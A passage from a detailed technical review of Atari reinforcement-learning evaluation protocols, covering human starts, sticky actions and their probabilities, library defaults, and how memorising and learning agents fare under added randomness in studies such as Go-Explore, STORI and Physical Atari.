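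A deterministic agent has at most 100 traces under this protocol, so its lowest score is again easy to compute, but it is harder to interpret. Machado and colleagues object that scores from different human starts are not comparable, and give Pong as an example. A player can score 21 points in a full game, but if the person has already scored 15, the agent can add at most 6. Late starts also leave less time before the limit. The lowest score may therefore come from the start with the fewest points left to win, and have little to do with how well the agent played. An evaluator interested in failures would do better to count a specific event, such as a lost life, or to compare two agents from the same start.

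Machado and colleagues also doubt that researchers can choose starting states that are both meaningful and free of bias. The results depend on who played and on how far into the game the states are sampled. Hessel and colleagues sampled only from the early part of the expert's play, which avoids some of the problem with late starts but tests a narrower range of situations. If a sampled state comes just before an unavoidable death, every agent will fail from it, regardless of skill.

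### How far scores fall from no-op to human starts

Two studies compared the protocols across dozens of games. The agents they tested included Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues designed to correct DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. DQN's learning target uses the highest of several estimated action values, which is often too high by chance. Double DQN chooses the action with its current network but takes that action's value from an older copy of the network, which makes these overestimates less likely to enter the target.

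The table gives median human-normalised scores across games.

| Study | Agent | Games | No-op starts | Human starts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Hasselt and colleagues | DQN | 49 | 93.5% | 47.5% | 49% |
| van Hasselt and colleagues | Double DQN | 49 | 114.7% | 88.4% | 23% |
| Hessel and colleagues | DQN | 57 | 79% | 68% | 14% |
| Hessel and colleagues | Double DQN | 57 | 117% | 110% | 6% |
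| Hessel and colleagues | Rainbow | 57 | 223% | 153% | 31% |

Every agent did worse from human starts. Hessel and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of how far an agent has "over-fit to its own trajectories", meaning that it has learned to play better in situations its own play leads to than in those another player would reach. By this measure, Rainbow overfits more than DQN, although it still plays much better than DQN from human starts.

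Van Hasselt and colleagues emphasise that Double DQN kept more of its score than DQN did when play began from human starts. They take this as a sign that it had learned to generalise rather than exploit the determinism of the games. A tuned version reached a median of 116.7% from human starts, slightly above the untuned version's score from no-op starts.

Results from Nair and colleagues' own agent, Gorila, support the link with unfamiliar states. Gorila is a version of DQN with 100 copies playing in parallel. Its median score over the 49 games fell from 96% to 78%, much less than DQN's did in the same games. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila generalised better because it had seen many more states during training.

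The size of the drop from no-op starts to human starts is a poor measure of overfitting. DQN's median fell by 49% in one comparison and 14% in the other, which used different DQN results and a larger set of games. In the comparison by van Hasselt and colleagues, the time limit also rose from 5 minutes with no-op starts to 30 minutes with human starts.

The reference scores changed as well. In Nair and colleagues' appendix, DQN's raw score in Seaquest fell by 47%, from 5,286 to 2,794, but its normalised score fell by 75%, mainly because the human reference doubled from about 20,200 to 40,400. In Assault, DQN's raw score hardly changed, but its normalised score rose from 246% to 685% because the human reference fell by more than half.

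Comparing DQN with random play avoids the human reference, and both players began from the same states. With no-op starts, DQN scored at least as well as random play in all 49 games. With human starts, it scored worse than random play in seven: Asterix, Asteroids, Double Dunk, Gravitar, Private Eye, Video Pinball and Wizard of Wor. In Asterix, its average score dropped from 6,012 with no-op starts to 125 with human starts, while random play scored 165. These results are stronger evidence of a real weakness than the medians are, because a shift in the scoring scale cannot explain why a trained agent does worse than random play.

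An average of 125 over the 100 starts could still hide large differences between them. DQN might have done badly from every start, or it might have done reasonably well from a few and scored nothing from the rest. Readers could tell which only if the evaluator published the score from each start.

### What random starts leave unchanged

Once the agent takes over, the game is as deterministic as before. Machado and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the protocol never interferes with the agent's choice of actions. But an agent can also still exploit a bug that needs perfect timing, which they say happens in Q\*bert.

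Random starts also do not rule out memorised play. An agent can store a list of actions for each of 30 starts, identify its start from the first few screens, and play back the matching list. Machado and colleagues note that such methods still do well with both no-op starts and human starts. With human starts, the agent would need to practise from the same 100 states, so keeping those states out of training makes memorisation much harder.

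How much the starts vary also depends on the game. Machado and colleagues report that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, so a deterministic agent effectively has only one start there.

Many researchers have since moved away from no-op starts as the main test. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) call the protocol "now deprecated" in *First return, then explore* and exclude results that rely on it alone from their list of the best previous score in each game. They set aside Agent57's above-human scores for the same reason, which they say came from easier, mostly deterministic conditions. They tested their own trained Atari agents with sticky actions, which keep disturbing the game after the agent takes over.

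## Sticky actions and other randomness during play

Sticky actions add randomness throughout an episode. On every frame, there is a fixed probability that the emulator repeats the action it executed on the previous frame instead of executing the one the agent has just chosen. In a 2018 journal paper, Machado and colleagues proposed this rule as the standard for both training and testing. The option had existed since version 0.5.0 of the ALE, from June 2015, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026).

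### The rule and its three aims

Let aₜ be the action the agent chooses on frame t and Aₜ the action the emulator executes. With stickiness ς,

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The second line refers to the action the emulator last executed, which may differ from the agent's last choice. Suppose an agent switches from left to right and keeps choosing right. The emulator can still execute left for several frames, because each repeat makes left the last executed action again. If the emulator repeated the agent's last choice instead, the switch would be delayed by at most one frame.

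Machado and colleagues had three aims for the design:

- The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the last executed action, so that the noise brings in as little history as possible.
- The games should not become harder for agents that don't rely on determinism.
- Programmers should be able to add the rule to the ALE without changing Stella, the emulator underneath.

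The rule meets the first and third aims, since the ALE only has to store one action and sometimes repeat it in place of the new one. Whether it meets the second is an empirical question that depends on ς. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the default of 0.25 is the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any delay or control lag. Although the testers did not notice this level of stickiness, Farama warns that it can lower agents' performance, so training curves are comparable only if they use the same setting.

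### How long a new action waits

Suppose the agent has been choosing left, switches to right, and keeps choosing right. For the new action to wait exactly k frames, the emulator must repeat "left" k times in a row and then accept "right":

P(wait = k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς)

This is a geometric distribution. The chance of waiting at least k frames is ςᵏ, and the average wait is the sum of those chances over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

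ς + ς² + ς³ + … = ς / (1 − ς)

With ς = 0.25 the average is a third of a frame, or about 5.6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. The new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, after one frame 18.8% of the time and after two frames 4.7% of the time. It waits three frames or more in the remaining 1.6% of cases. (The preprint by Machado and colleagues prints the formula with ς and 1 − ς exchanged, which would make the average wait three frames.)

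Short delays are enough to spoil a recorded list of actions. If a trick needs ten changes of action, each on a specific frame, the emulator executes all ten on time with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. For a hundred changes, the probability is about one in three trillion. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move, but an open-loop policy continues with the same list of actions.

A repeat makes no difference when the agent chooses the same action again, so the amount of noise depends on how often the policy changes action. An agent that always chooses the same action gets none. Over five minutes at 15 decisions a second, an agent that changes its action at every decision makes 4,500 changes, and about 1,125 of them take effect late. If it changes its action at one decision in ten, only about 112 changes take effect late. An agent that changes actions more often can therefore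 face much more disturbance than another agent tested with the same ς.

### Sticky actions with a frame skip of four

Frame skip makes sticky actions milder than the figure of 25% suggests. The emulator draws afresh on each of the four frames that a decision covers, and once it has accepted the new action, further repeats only repeat that action. A changed action runs for all four frames in 75% of cases. For the agent to lose the whole decision, the emulator has to repeat the old action four times in a row:

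0.25⁴ = 1/256 ≈ 0.39%

In a five-minute episode with 4,500 changes, this happens about 18 times on average. In most other late changes, the agent loses only one frame out of four.

Higher values of ς make long waits much more common:

| Stickiness ς | Average wait in frames | Chance of losing a whole changed decision | Lost decisions in 4,500 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01% | 0.45 |
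| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.25% | 281 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 31.6% | 1,424 |

These figures assume that the program applies the rule on every frame, as the ALE does. Gymnasium, a library that connects agents to environments, also has a general-purpose sticky-action wrapper, a layer of code around the game. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows that the wrapper repeats actions per step of the environment it encloses. If each of those steps already covers four frames, the agent loses a changed decision 25% of the time, which is 64 times as often. The five-minute episode would then contain about 1,125 lost decisions instead of 18. Placing the wrapper inside the frame skip avoids this because it then acts on single frames. If a paper's code uses such a wrapper, readers can't tell from "ς = 0.25" alone which rate applies.

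### Information the agent may not have

With sticky actions, the next state depends on the current state, the agent's choice and Aₜ₋₁, the last action the emulator executed. If the agent chooses "right", there is a 25% chance that the emulator executes "left" instead if its last action was "left", and no chance if its last action was "right". The game state alone is therefore no longer enough to predict what happens next, and only the pair (sₜ, Aₜ₋₁) has the Markov property.

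The agent may not observe Aₜ₋₁. It could record its own choices, but the emulator does not always execute them. A network like DQN's, which receives only the last few frames, has to infer the executed action from movement on the screen.

With a frame skip of four, this gap in the agent's knowledge is small. Within those four frames, the emulator switches to the agent's choice with probability 255/256, so an agent that remembers its last choice can infer the last executed action with 99.6% certainty. Without frame skip, the figure is 75%. The high certainty with frame skip is probably why researchers can mostly treat sticky actions as ordinary randomness and ignore the hidden variable.

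An evaluator who wants to study a failure has a similar problem, because replaying the agent's choices reproduces the failure only if the emulator makes the same random draws. In version 0.7.0 of the ALE, the Farama Foundation added a function that copies the emulator's state with or without the state of its random number generator. The evaluator can replay the failure exactly from a copy that includes the generator. Running many different continuations from a copy without it helps show whether the agent was already bound to fail at that point or had bad luck afterwards.

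### Why the strict worst case says little

With sticky actions, the emulator can repeat an action any finite number of times. Suppose a Breakout episode opens with a no-op. The emulator could repeat that no-op for all 108,000 frames up to the time limit, with probability 0.25¹⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. It would then never execute any of the agent's choices, so the ball would never be served and the score would be 0.

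This trace is possible for every agent. Because Breakout never takes points away, the minimum score under sticky actions is exactly 0 for a perfect player, for DQN and for a program that presses buttons at random, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Asking whether any possible trace contains a failure is no better. If the failure is losing a life in Q\*bert, the answer is "yes" for almost any agent that moves around the pyramid, because well-timed repeats can carry it over the edge.

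One way to keep the minimum useful is to take it over a restricted set of traces, such as those in which no change of action is delayed by more than ten frames. With ς = 0.25, an episode with 4,500 changes meets this limit about 99.9% of the time. But the set is still far too large to check. Even if each change could be delayed by at most one frame, 30 changes would give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and an agent can make 30 changes in two seconds.

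The remaining options are the failure probability and a low quantile of the score. If each episode uses fresh random numbers, the bound of about 3/n on the failure probability after n episodes without a failure applies even to a deterministic agent.

Any such estimate applies to only one value of ς, and estimates for rare failures depend steeply on that value. Suppose a failure requires ten repeats in a row at one critical moment. With ς = 0.25, its probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Doubling ς to 0.5 makes the failure 1,024 times as likely, or about one in a thousand, without any change in the agent.

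### Other ways to disturb the game

Researchers have used or considered several other kinds of randomness during play. The drawbacks below come mainly from Machado and colleagues, who were arguing for their own method, but most follow directly from how each alternative works.

- **Uniform action noise.** With a small probability, the environment replaces the agent's action with one drawn at random from all the legal actions. This resembles the epsilon-greedy exploration that many agents already use in training. Its drawback is that it can introduce a move no sensible player would make, such as a jump off the pyramid in Q\*bert. Sticky actions only ever prolong something the agent recently chose.
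- **Random frame skip.** Each action lasts for a random number of frames. In the older Atari environments in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, the number was 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent's choice always takes effect immediately, which gives it perfect reaction time, but it cannot respond to anything that happens before the action ends. The method also forces every agent to use frame skip.
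- **Random delay.** A new action takes effect only after a randomly drawn number of frames, and the old action continues in the meantime.
- **Asynchronous play.** The game runs on without waiting for the agent, so the time the agent needs to compute and communicate becomes part of the task. Minecraft, StarCraft and robots can work this way. Results then depend on the hardware and are hard to reproduce, and with a fast enough connection the game becomes deterministic again.

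Random frame skip also complicates discounting. An agent usually applies the discount factor γ once per decision, so a reward 60 frames away could be 15 to 30 decisions away. With γ = 0.99, the agent would discount it to between 86% and 74% of its value, depending only on the skip lengths the environment drew.

By contrast, random frame skip limits the effect of chance. No action lasts longer than four frames, and the emulator executes every action the agent chooses, so the worst trace still depends on how the agent plays. But each action can have one of three lengths, which makes far too many traces to enumerate in all but very short games.

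Random delays look almost the same as sticky actions. Machado and colleagues explain the difference with an example from Q\*bert, in which the player is hopping towards a cube at the edge of the pyramid. If the joystick is still pressed in the same direction on landing, the player hops again, falls off and loses a life. A careful agent switches to no-op while still in the air.

With sticky actions, that no-op has a 75% chance of taking effect on each remaining frame. If the agent switches four frames before landing, the probability that the old direction continues until landing is 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. With a random delay, the old direction continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent does.

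The difference can be large even when the average delay is the same. If 23 out of 24 actions took effect at once and the other waited eight frames, the average delay would also be a third of a frame, but the old direction would still be active on landing in 4.2% of cases, more than ten times as often.

Sticky actions and random delays would be identical if the delay followed a geometric distribution and the emulator then executed the agent's latest choice. The advantage of sticky actions is that long waits are very rare and an old command never sits in a queue after the agent has chosen a different one.

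Machado and colleagues accept that any randomness during play reduces the agent's control throughout the episode, but they argue that sticky actions reduce it only slightly. The case for sticky actions over uniform noise is strong in games with cliffs and other hazards that kill instantly. For a robot or a slow model with long delays, asynchronous play would be a more realistic test, because sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 almost never delay a command by more than a tenth of a second.

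### Current software defaults

The ALE, whose latest release is *ale-py 0.12.1* from August 2026 (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026), turns sticky actions on by default, with ς = 0.25. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to keep that setting and report it. But many experiments run the games through other interfaces, and several of those interfaces turn sticky actions off.

Farama now registers two versions of each game. The one ending in "v5" follows the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, with a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of four. The one ending in "NoFrameskip-v4", which Farama describes as the most popular environment, has no sticky actions and leaves frame skip to the user.

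The same split appears in software for running many games at once. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* gives a default stickiness of 0 for the ALE's own parallel version. EnvPool, a separate library for fast parallel play, also sets it to 0. Its task names end in "v5", but its settings follow NoFrameskip-v4, according to EnvPool's *Atari* documentation. EnvPool's "Breakout-v5" therefore has no sticky actions by default, while "ALE/Breakout-v5" has them. The default is also 0 in the Atari environment of OpenEnv, a collection of environments for training agents, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

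| Environment | Default stickiness | Default frame skip |
|---|---|---|
| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 0 | 1 |
| ALE's parallel version (AtariVectorEnv) | 0 | 4 |
| EnvPool's Breakout-v5 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenEnv's Atari environment | 0 | 4 |
| Breakout-v0 (older) | 0.25 | 2, 3 or 4 at random |
| Breakout-v4 (older) | 0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random |

According to the Farama Foundation, the v5 environments used a frame skip of five until version 0.7.4, in February 2022. When an agent changes its action, the chance that the new action is never carried out is 0.10% with a skip of five, compared with 0.39% with a skip of four.

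Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, provides sticky actions as a separate wrapper. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* sets no default for the wrapper's repeat probability, so anyone who uses the wrapper directly has to choose one.

Both parallel environments still begin each episode with up to 30 random no-ops. If the other settings are left at their defaults, these no-ops are the only source of variation between a deterministic agent's episodes. EnvPool uses random seed 42 unless the user supplies another, so repeating a test may add no new evidence.

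### Sticky actions in recent benchmarks

Research that follows the protocol of Machado and colleagues still uses sticky actions. In *CALE*, Farebrother and Castro (2024) extended the ALE so that agents could use continuous joystick movements instead of choosing from 18 actions. They trained agents on 60 games for 200 million frames each, with sticky actions and a frame skip of four.

Tests of vision-language models, which take in both images and text, are less consistent. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes ten games for two or more players. One is Atari Pong, played with a stickiness of 0.25 and 1 to 30 idle steps at the start. On a scale where random play is 0 and a strong reference agent is 100, OpenAI's o3 scored 8.6 in Pong and human players scored 66.5. Given the human score, the noise is unlikely to be the main reason for o3's low score.

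Fu and colleagues switched sticky actions off in AtariBench to remove this source of randomness. The game pauses while a model chooses a list of one to ten actions, and the model sees the results only after the list has run. Without sticky actions, the emulator carries out every list exactly as written. Each action lasts three frames, so with a stickiness of 0.25, an action that differs from the one before would be dropped in 1.6% of cases (0.25³). For a list of ten such actions, the chance of losing at least one would be about 15%.

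AtariBench also compares the models with specialised reinforcement-learning agents, which ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which trained agents were available. This is good evidence that the specialists play better under deterministic conditions, but it doesn't show how much of its score either group would keep if a few actions were delayed.

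## What added randomness does to memorising agents and to learning agents

When an evaluator adds randomness, an agent that has memorised a game should lose most of its score, while an agent that has learned to react to the screen should keep most of it. Both predictions largely hold for average scores. But in many of the experiments the agents also trained with the noise, so the results show how well an algorithm learns in a noisy game. To test how a policy performs under a disturbance that was absent from training, the evaluator has to stop training before adding the noise, and the losses in such tests are often much larger.

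### How the Brute memorises a game

The Brute is the clearest example of a memorising agent. Machado and colleagues use this algorithm to show how far an agent can get by exploiting determinism. It identifies its situation by its history, which is all the actions and screens since the reset, and stores these histories in a tree. The root is the reset, and each branch is an action leading to the screen that followed. In a deterministic game, an action taken after a given history always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once to record that result.

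At the end of an episode, the Brute works backwards from the last step to the first and updates the value of each action it took:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b)

Here h is the history, r is the reward that followed action a, h′ is the longer history that resulted, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions b. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity. The value q̂(h, a) is the most points any episode so far has collected from history h onward, starting with action a. It can be too low, because a better continuation may exist, but in a deterministic game it is never too high.

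The Brute then takes the action with the highest value at each step, which amounts to replaying its best episode. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, though less often at points it has visited many times. Suppose its best episode scored 200 and a random action at decision 900 leads to a new history. Every action there is untried, and nothing the Brute has learned about other histories carries over, however similar the screens look. It therefore breaks the tie at random and keeps playing at random until the game ends. If the episode finishes with 230 points, the new ending replaces the old one.

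In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, this was enough to beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. They suggest that it works because most Atari games reward an overall purpose and single actions have little effect.

### Memorising with a neural network

An agent can also memorise without storing a list of actions. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, evolved neural networks to play 61 games. One of their methods, NEAT, evolves both the layout of a network's connections and their weights. Hausknecht and Stone later compared two agents from this line of work:

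- Memorizing-NEAT evolved on fully deterministic games.
- Randomized-NEAT evolved on the same games, but with a 0.5% chance on each frame of a random action, which is about one every 3.3 seconds.

Memorizing-NEAT is a network that receives information about the game, so in principle it could react to what happens. But during evolution each candidate network was exposed to only one trace per game, and selection favoured whatever scored well along that trace, so its responses to other screens did not affect whether it survived.

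Hausknecht and Stone tested the trained networks under three kinds of noise. To compare results across 61 games, they converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it was above or below that game's average.

- **Idle starts.** Each game began with 0 to 499 no-ops, or up to 8.3 seconds of waiting. Memorizing-NEAT's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero either way. Randomized-NEAT also did much worse.
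- **Random actions.** A 0.5% chance of a random action on each frame was enough to reduce memorizing-NEAT's scores drastically.
- **Repeated actions.** Repeating the previous action at random, as sticky actions do, hurt memorizing-NEAT at least as much as random actions did. It had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

Hausknecht and Stone wanted noise that lowers the memoriser's scores without affecting the other agent's, so they preferred repeated actions. The comparison somewhat favoured that choice, because Randomized-NEAT had evolved with disturbances to its actions and never with a long idle start, which left it better prepared for two of the three tests. Standing still for eight seconds can also put any player in a bad position.

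In the undisturbed games, memorizing-NEAT scored higher than randomized-NEAT. A leaderboard based on deterministic play would therefore have ranked the more fragile agent first.

### Five games with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, an older kind of learner that estimates action values as a weighted sum of hand-designed features of the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, with a frame skip of five and episodes of at most five minutes. The scores below are averaged over the last 100 training episodes, then over 24 training runs (five for DQN). The columns give the score without sticky actions and with a stickiness of 0.25.

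| Game | Brute, 0 | Brute, 0.25 | Sarsa, 0 | Sarsa, 0.25 | DQN, 0 | DQN, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute loses between 62% and 100% of its score. In Asterix, it falls from about twice DQN's score to about a tenth of it. Its noisy scores of 148 in Space Invaders and 0 in Freeway match the reference scores for random play, as expected from its design. With a frame skip of five, each change of action can lead to six different histories, depending on how long the new action is delayed. Ten changes can lead to 60 million, but the whole training run contains only 10 million decisions. The Brute soon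 reaches a history it has never stored, and from there it plays at random.

DQN's changes range from an 11% loss in Asterix to a 2% gain in Seaquest and Space Invaders. With only five runs, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. Sarsa does worse in all five games, losing between 1% and 19%, and its losses in Asterix and Space Invaders are well beyond what chance would produce over 24 runs. The added randomness is meant to leave the games no harder for agents that don't rely on determinism. DQN's results are consistent with that aim, but Sarsa's are consistent with it only if Sarsa had been exploiting determinism to some extent.

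These agents were trained with the same stickiness they were scored on. The DQN networks that averaged 3,123 in Asterix had trained for 50 million frames with sticky actions, and they are different networks from the ones that averaged 3,501 in the deterministic game. The table is good evidence that DQN can learn in a noisy game and that the Brute cannot, but it does not show how much a DQN network trained in the deterministic game would lose if noise were added only in testing. Even the deterministic runs included some randomness, because DQN explored with ε = 0.01, or one random action about every eight seconds.

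### Rainbow under stricter rules

Added randomness usually lowers the scores of stronger agents too. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) presented *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, and used it to train DQN and a simplified Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions typically lowered the scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow outscored DQN under both conditions.

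The ranking of agents was less stable when several rules changed together. In Seaquest, when each agent used the settings from its original paper, C51 was the best by a large margin. C51 is a forerunner of IQN that also learns a distribution of returns. Rainbow also beat IQN, by a smaller margin. With Dopamine's default settings, IQN came first. These defaults add sticky actions, but they also end training episodes at game over instead of at each lost life, and they change how much some of the agents explore. Castro and colleagues found that the rule for ending episodes could make a dramatic difference by itself.

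The same difficulty affects the most striking figure on Rainbow. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed SABER, a stricter protocol that builds on the recommendations of Machado and colleagues and scores agents on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% over 58 games. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, its median was 2.61%. The mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and Rainbow beat the world record in one game instead of two.

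A drop of 1.59 percentage points sounds small, but it is 38% of the original median and almost as large as the gap of 1.8 points between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. It would be a mistake to credit all of it to sticky actions, because other things changed as well:

- The agent no longer received a signal when it lost a life.
- It had to choose among all 18 actions in every game, including actions that do nothing there.
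- The new scores are averages over 100 consecutive training episodes. The original ones came from the best policy found during training, which biases them upwards.
- The software was a new implementation, and most games had only one training run.

The result from Castro and colleagues on how episodes end suggests that the life signal could account for a good part of the drop. The larger action set may matter less. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), John Carmack, a game programmer who now works on reinforcement learning, says that going from 4 actions to 18 has surprisingly little effect because agents quickly settle on a subset, but he gives no figures. Separating the effects would take runs that change one rule at a time.

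### The dispute over Go-Explore

Go-Explore is an algorithm for games with very rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It led researchers to ask whether an agent should be allowed to train in a deterministic version of a game if it is tested in one with added randomness.

The standard version of Go-Explore works in two phases. In the exploration phase, the emulator is deterministic. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, with similar-looking states grouped together. It picks one, restores the emulator to that state, takes random actions from there, and saves the best route to every new place it finds. This produces lists of actions that are as fragile as the Brute's. In the robustification phase, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using those lists as demonstrations, with randomness added to the game.

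When the announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018), appeared, the networks had been trained only with no-op starts. Readers objected that sticky actions had become the recommended test. In response, Stanley and Clune, the senior authors, first tested the existing networks with sticky actions, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the robustification phase. The table gives average scores. "Game knowledge" means that the exploration phase used facts such as the player's position and room number.

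| Game and version | Trained and tested with no-op starts | Trained with no-op starts, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, game knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

In the middle column, the networks faced the new noise without any chance to adapt, a test missing from the five-game comparison. They lost 45%, 85% and about 78% of their scores. Their closed-loop policies had already learned to handle random starts, but that skill carried over only partly to disturbances during play. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the score in two cases and 60% of it in the other. A small loss after retraining is therefore very weak evidence about how fragile the earlier policy was.

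Stanley and Clune argue that training without noise is often legitimate. Most uses of reinforcement learning will need a simulator, because current algorithms take unsafe actions and require enormous amounts of experience, and developers can usually make a simulator deterministic. If the final policy is reliable in a noisy world, they see no reason to care how it was trained. They accept that an agent learning directly in the real world must deal with noise from the start, and they propose separate benchmarks for the two situations.

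Toromanoff and colleagues required the same conditions in training and testing because they considered this closer to realistic tasks. Their objection concerns general learning agents and would hold even if Go-Explore's final networks were robust.

Stanley and Clune have the better argument for judging a finished agent, because the probability of failure depends on the policy and the test protocol, not on how the policy was produced. The stricter rule makes more sense for choosing an algorithm to run on a machine that has no simulator, because exact replays and restored states would not be available.

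Later work made the disagreement less pressing. Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions to the robustification phase in 11 difficult games, and the resulting networks beat the average human score in all of them. In seven games, the networks' average score with sticky actions was higher than the score from the deterministic exploration phase. In Gravitar it was much lower, 7,588 against 13,385. Each network learned from ten demonstrations and could improve on them, so noise may not be the only cause of these differences. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states using a learned policy, so it can train with noise throughout.

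### Randomness in the game itself

Sticky actions disturb only what the agent does. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, modified four Atari games to separate several sources of uncertainty:

- **Action noise.** With a probability of 30%, the game executes a random action in place of the agent's choice.
- **Random events.** In Breakout, a block that the ball hits has a 25% chance of staying in place and giving no points. In Bank Heist, the robber's car has a 0.1% chance of jumping to another city.
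- **Drift.** The rules change partway through an episode, for example after 300 steps.
- **Incomplete pictures.** The agent must work out the state of the game from the screen. This is the ordinary Atari setting, and it serves as the baseline.
- **Missing information.** The game hides something important, such as the ball over part of the screen.

The experiments tested two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. Each learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond, and uses it to improve its policy. Each agent trained in each modified game for 100,000 steps, in three separate runs, and then played 100 test episodes.

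| Game | Agent | Baseline | Action noise | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Breakout | STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | DreamerV3 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| Boxing | STORM | 86.2 | 29.5 | 54.7 |
| Gopher | DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 |
| Gopher | STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 |
| Bank Heist | DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 |
| Bank Heist | STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 |

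Action noise cut every score by more than half, even though the agents had trained with it. Barsainyan and colleagues mention sticky actions as an example of action noise, but the random replacement they used is much harsher. In Bank Heist they had to leave out some of the actions that press fire, because the agent kept killing itself with its own bombs. The table therefore can't be used to predict what a stickiness of 0.25 would do to these agents. With three runs per setting, some of the averages are also very uncertain. DreamerV3's average of 11,334 in Gopher has a standard deviation of 14,761 between runs, which Barsainyan and colleagues attribute to a quirk in how the modified game cancels rewards.

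An agent can keep its average score under added noise by avoiding the situations that the noise makes harder. When Bank Heist hid the city blocks in 75% of frames, DreamerV3 averaged 850 points, more than its baseline of 562, while STORM fell from 1,016 to 43. DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates, moved from city to city and robbed the banks close by, so the hidden blocks hardly affected it. STORM explored more widely and was more exposed to them. Barsainyan and colleagues regard DreamerV3's strategy as a shortcut rather than real robustness. It is still a good policy for somebody who cares only about failures in this game, but it becomes a problem if the agent has to go somewhere the shortcut doesn't work.

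Barsainyan and colleagues also checked whether the world models had learned how unpredictable the game was. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in Bank Heist, with and without random jumps between cities. The jumps raised the variance of the real game states by about 300, but raised the models' predicted variance by only about 0.01. An agent that relies on such a model has little incentive to prepare for a jump. But the evidence is thin, because with a 0.1% chance of a jump at each step, a 1,000-step run contains only about one.

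### A real joystick and a real delay

Hardware adds delays that are longer and less regular than any in the ALE. For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The game keeps running while the agent responds. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is roughly a human reaction time, and that excludes the time a large network needs to choose an action.

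The robot's delay of 165 milliseconds is about ten frames at 60 frames a second, and it applies to every action. With a stickiness of 0.25, a new action is delayed by ten frames or more only about once in a million changes of action, so passing a test with sticky actions is no evidence that an agent could cope with the robot's delay. But an agent can learn to anticipate a delay that is always about the same length.

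Javed and colleagues found that their agent could learn under these conditions, improving in all six games they tried in runs of five and a half hours. They then took policies trained for six hours and tested each one on the robot it had learned on and on a second robot of identical design. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, with the largest losses where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, the agent went on learning on the second robot, and its performance improved.

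This test also exposed finished policies to an unfamiliar but very mild disturbance. The agents lost points because of slight differences between two copies of the same machine, even though they had trained with physical delays, camera noise and occasional random actions. Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step, so the size of the effect on the worst games is unknown.

Carmack, a co-author of *Physical Atari*, reports that most classic agents without a world model get gradually worse as the delay before an action takes effect grows, and that they decline faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer, faster-learning algorithms fail because their predictions assume that an action takes effect at once. He thinks that much of their performance would return if a programmer built the right delay into the model, though this would sidestep the problem. Carmack also points out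 that results on the Atari 100k benchmark, where many of these newer algorithms became known, come from deterministic games.

### Does noise lead to safer margins?

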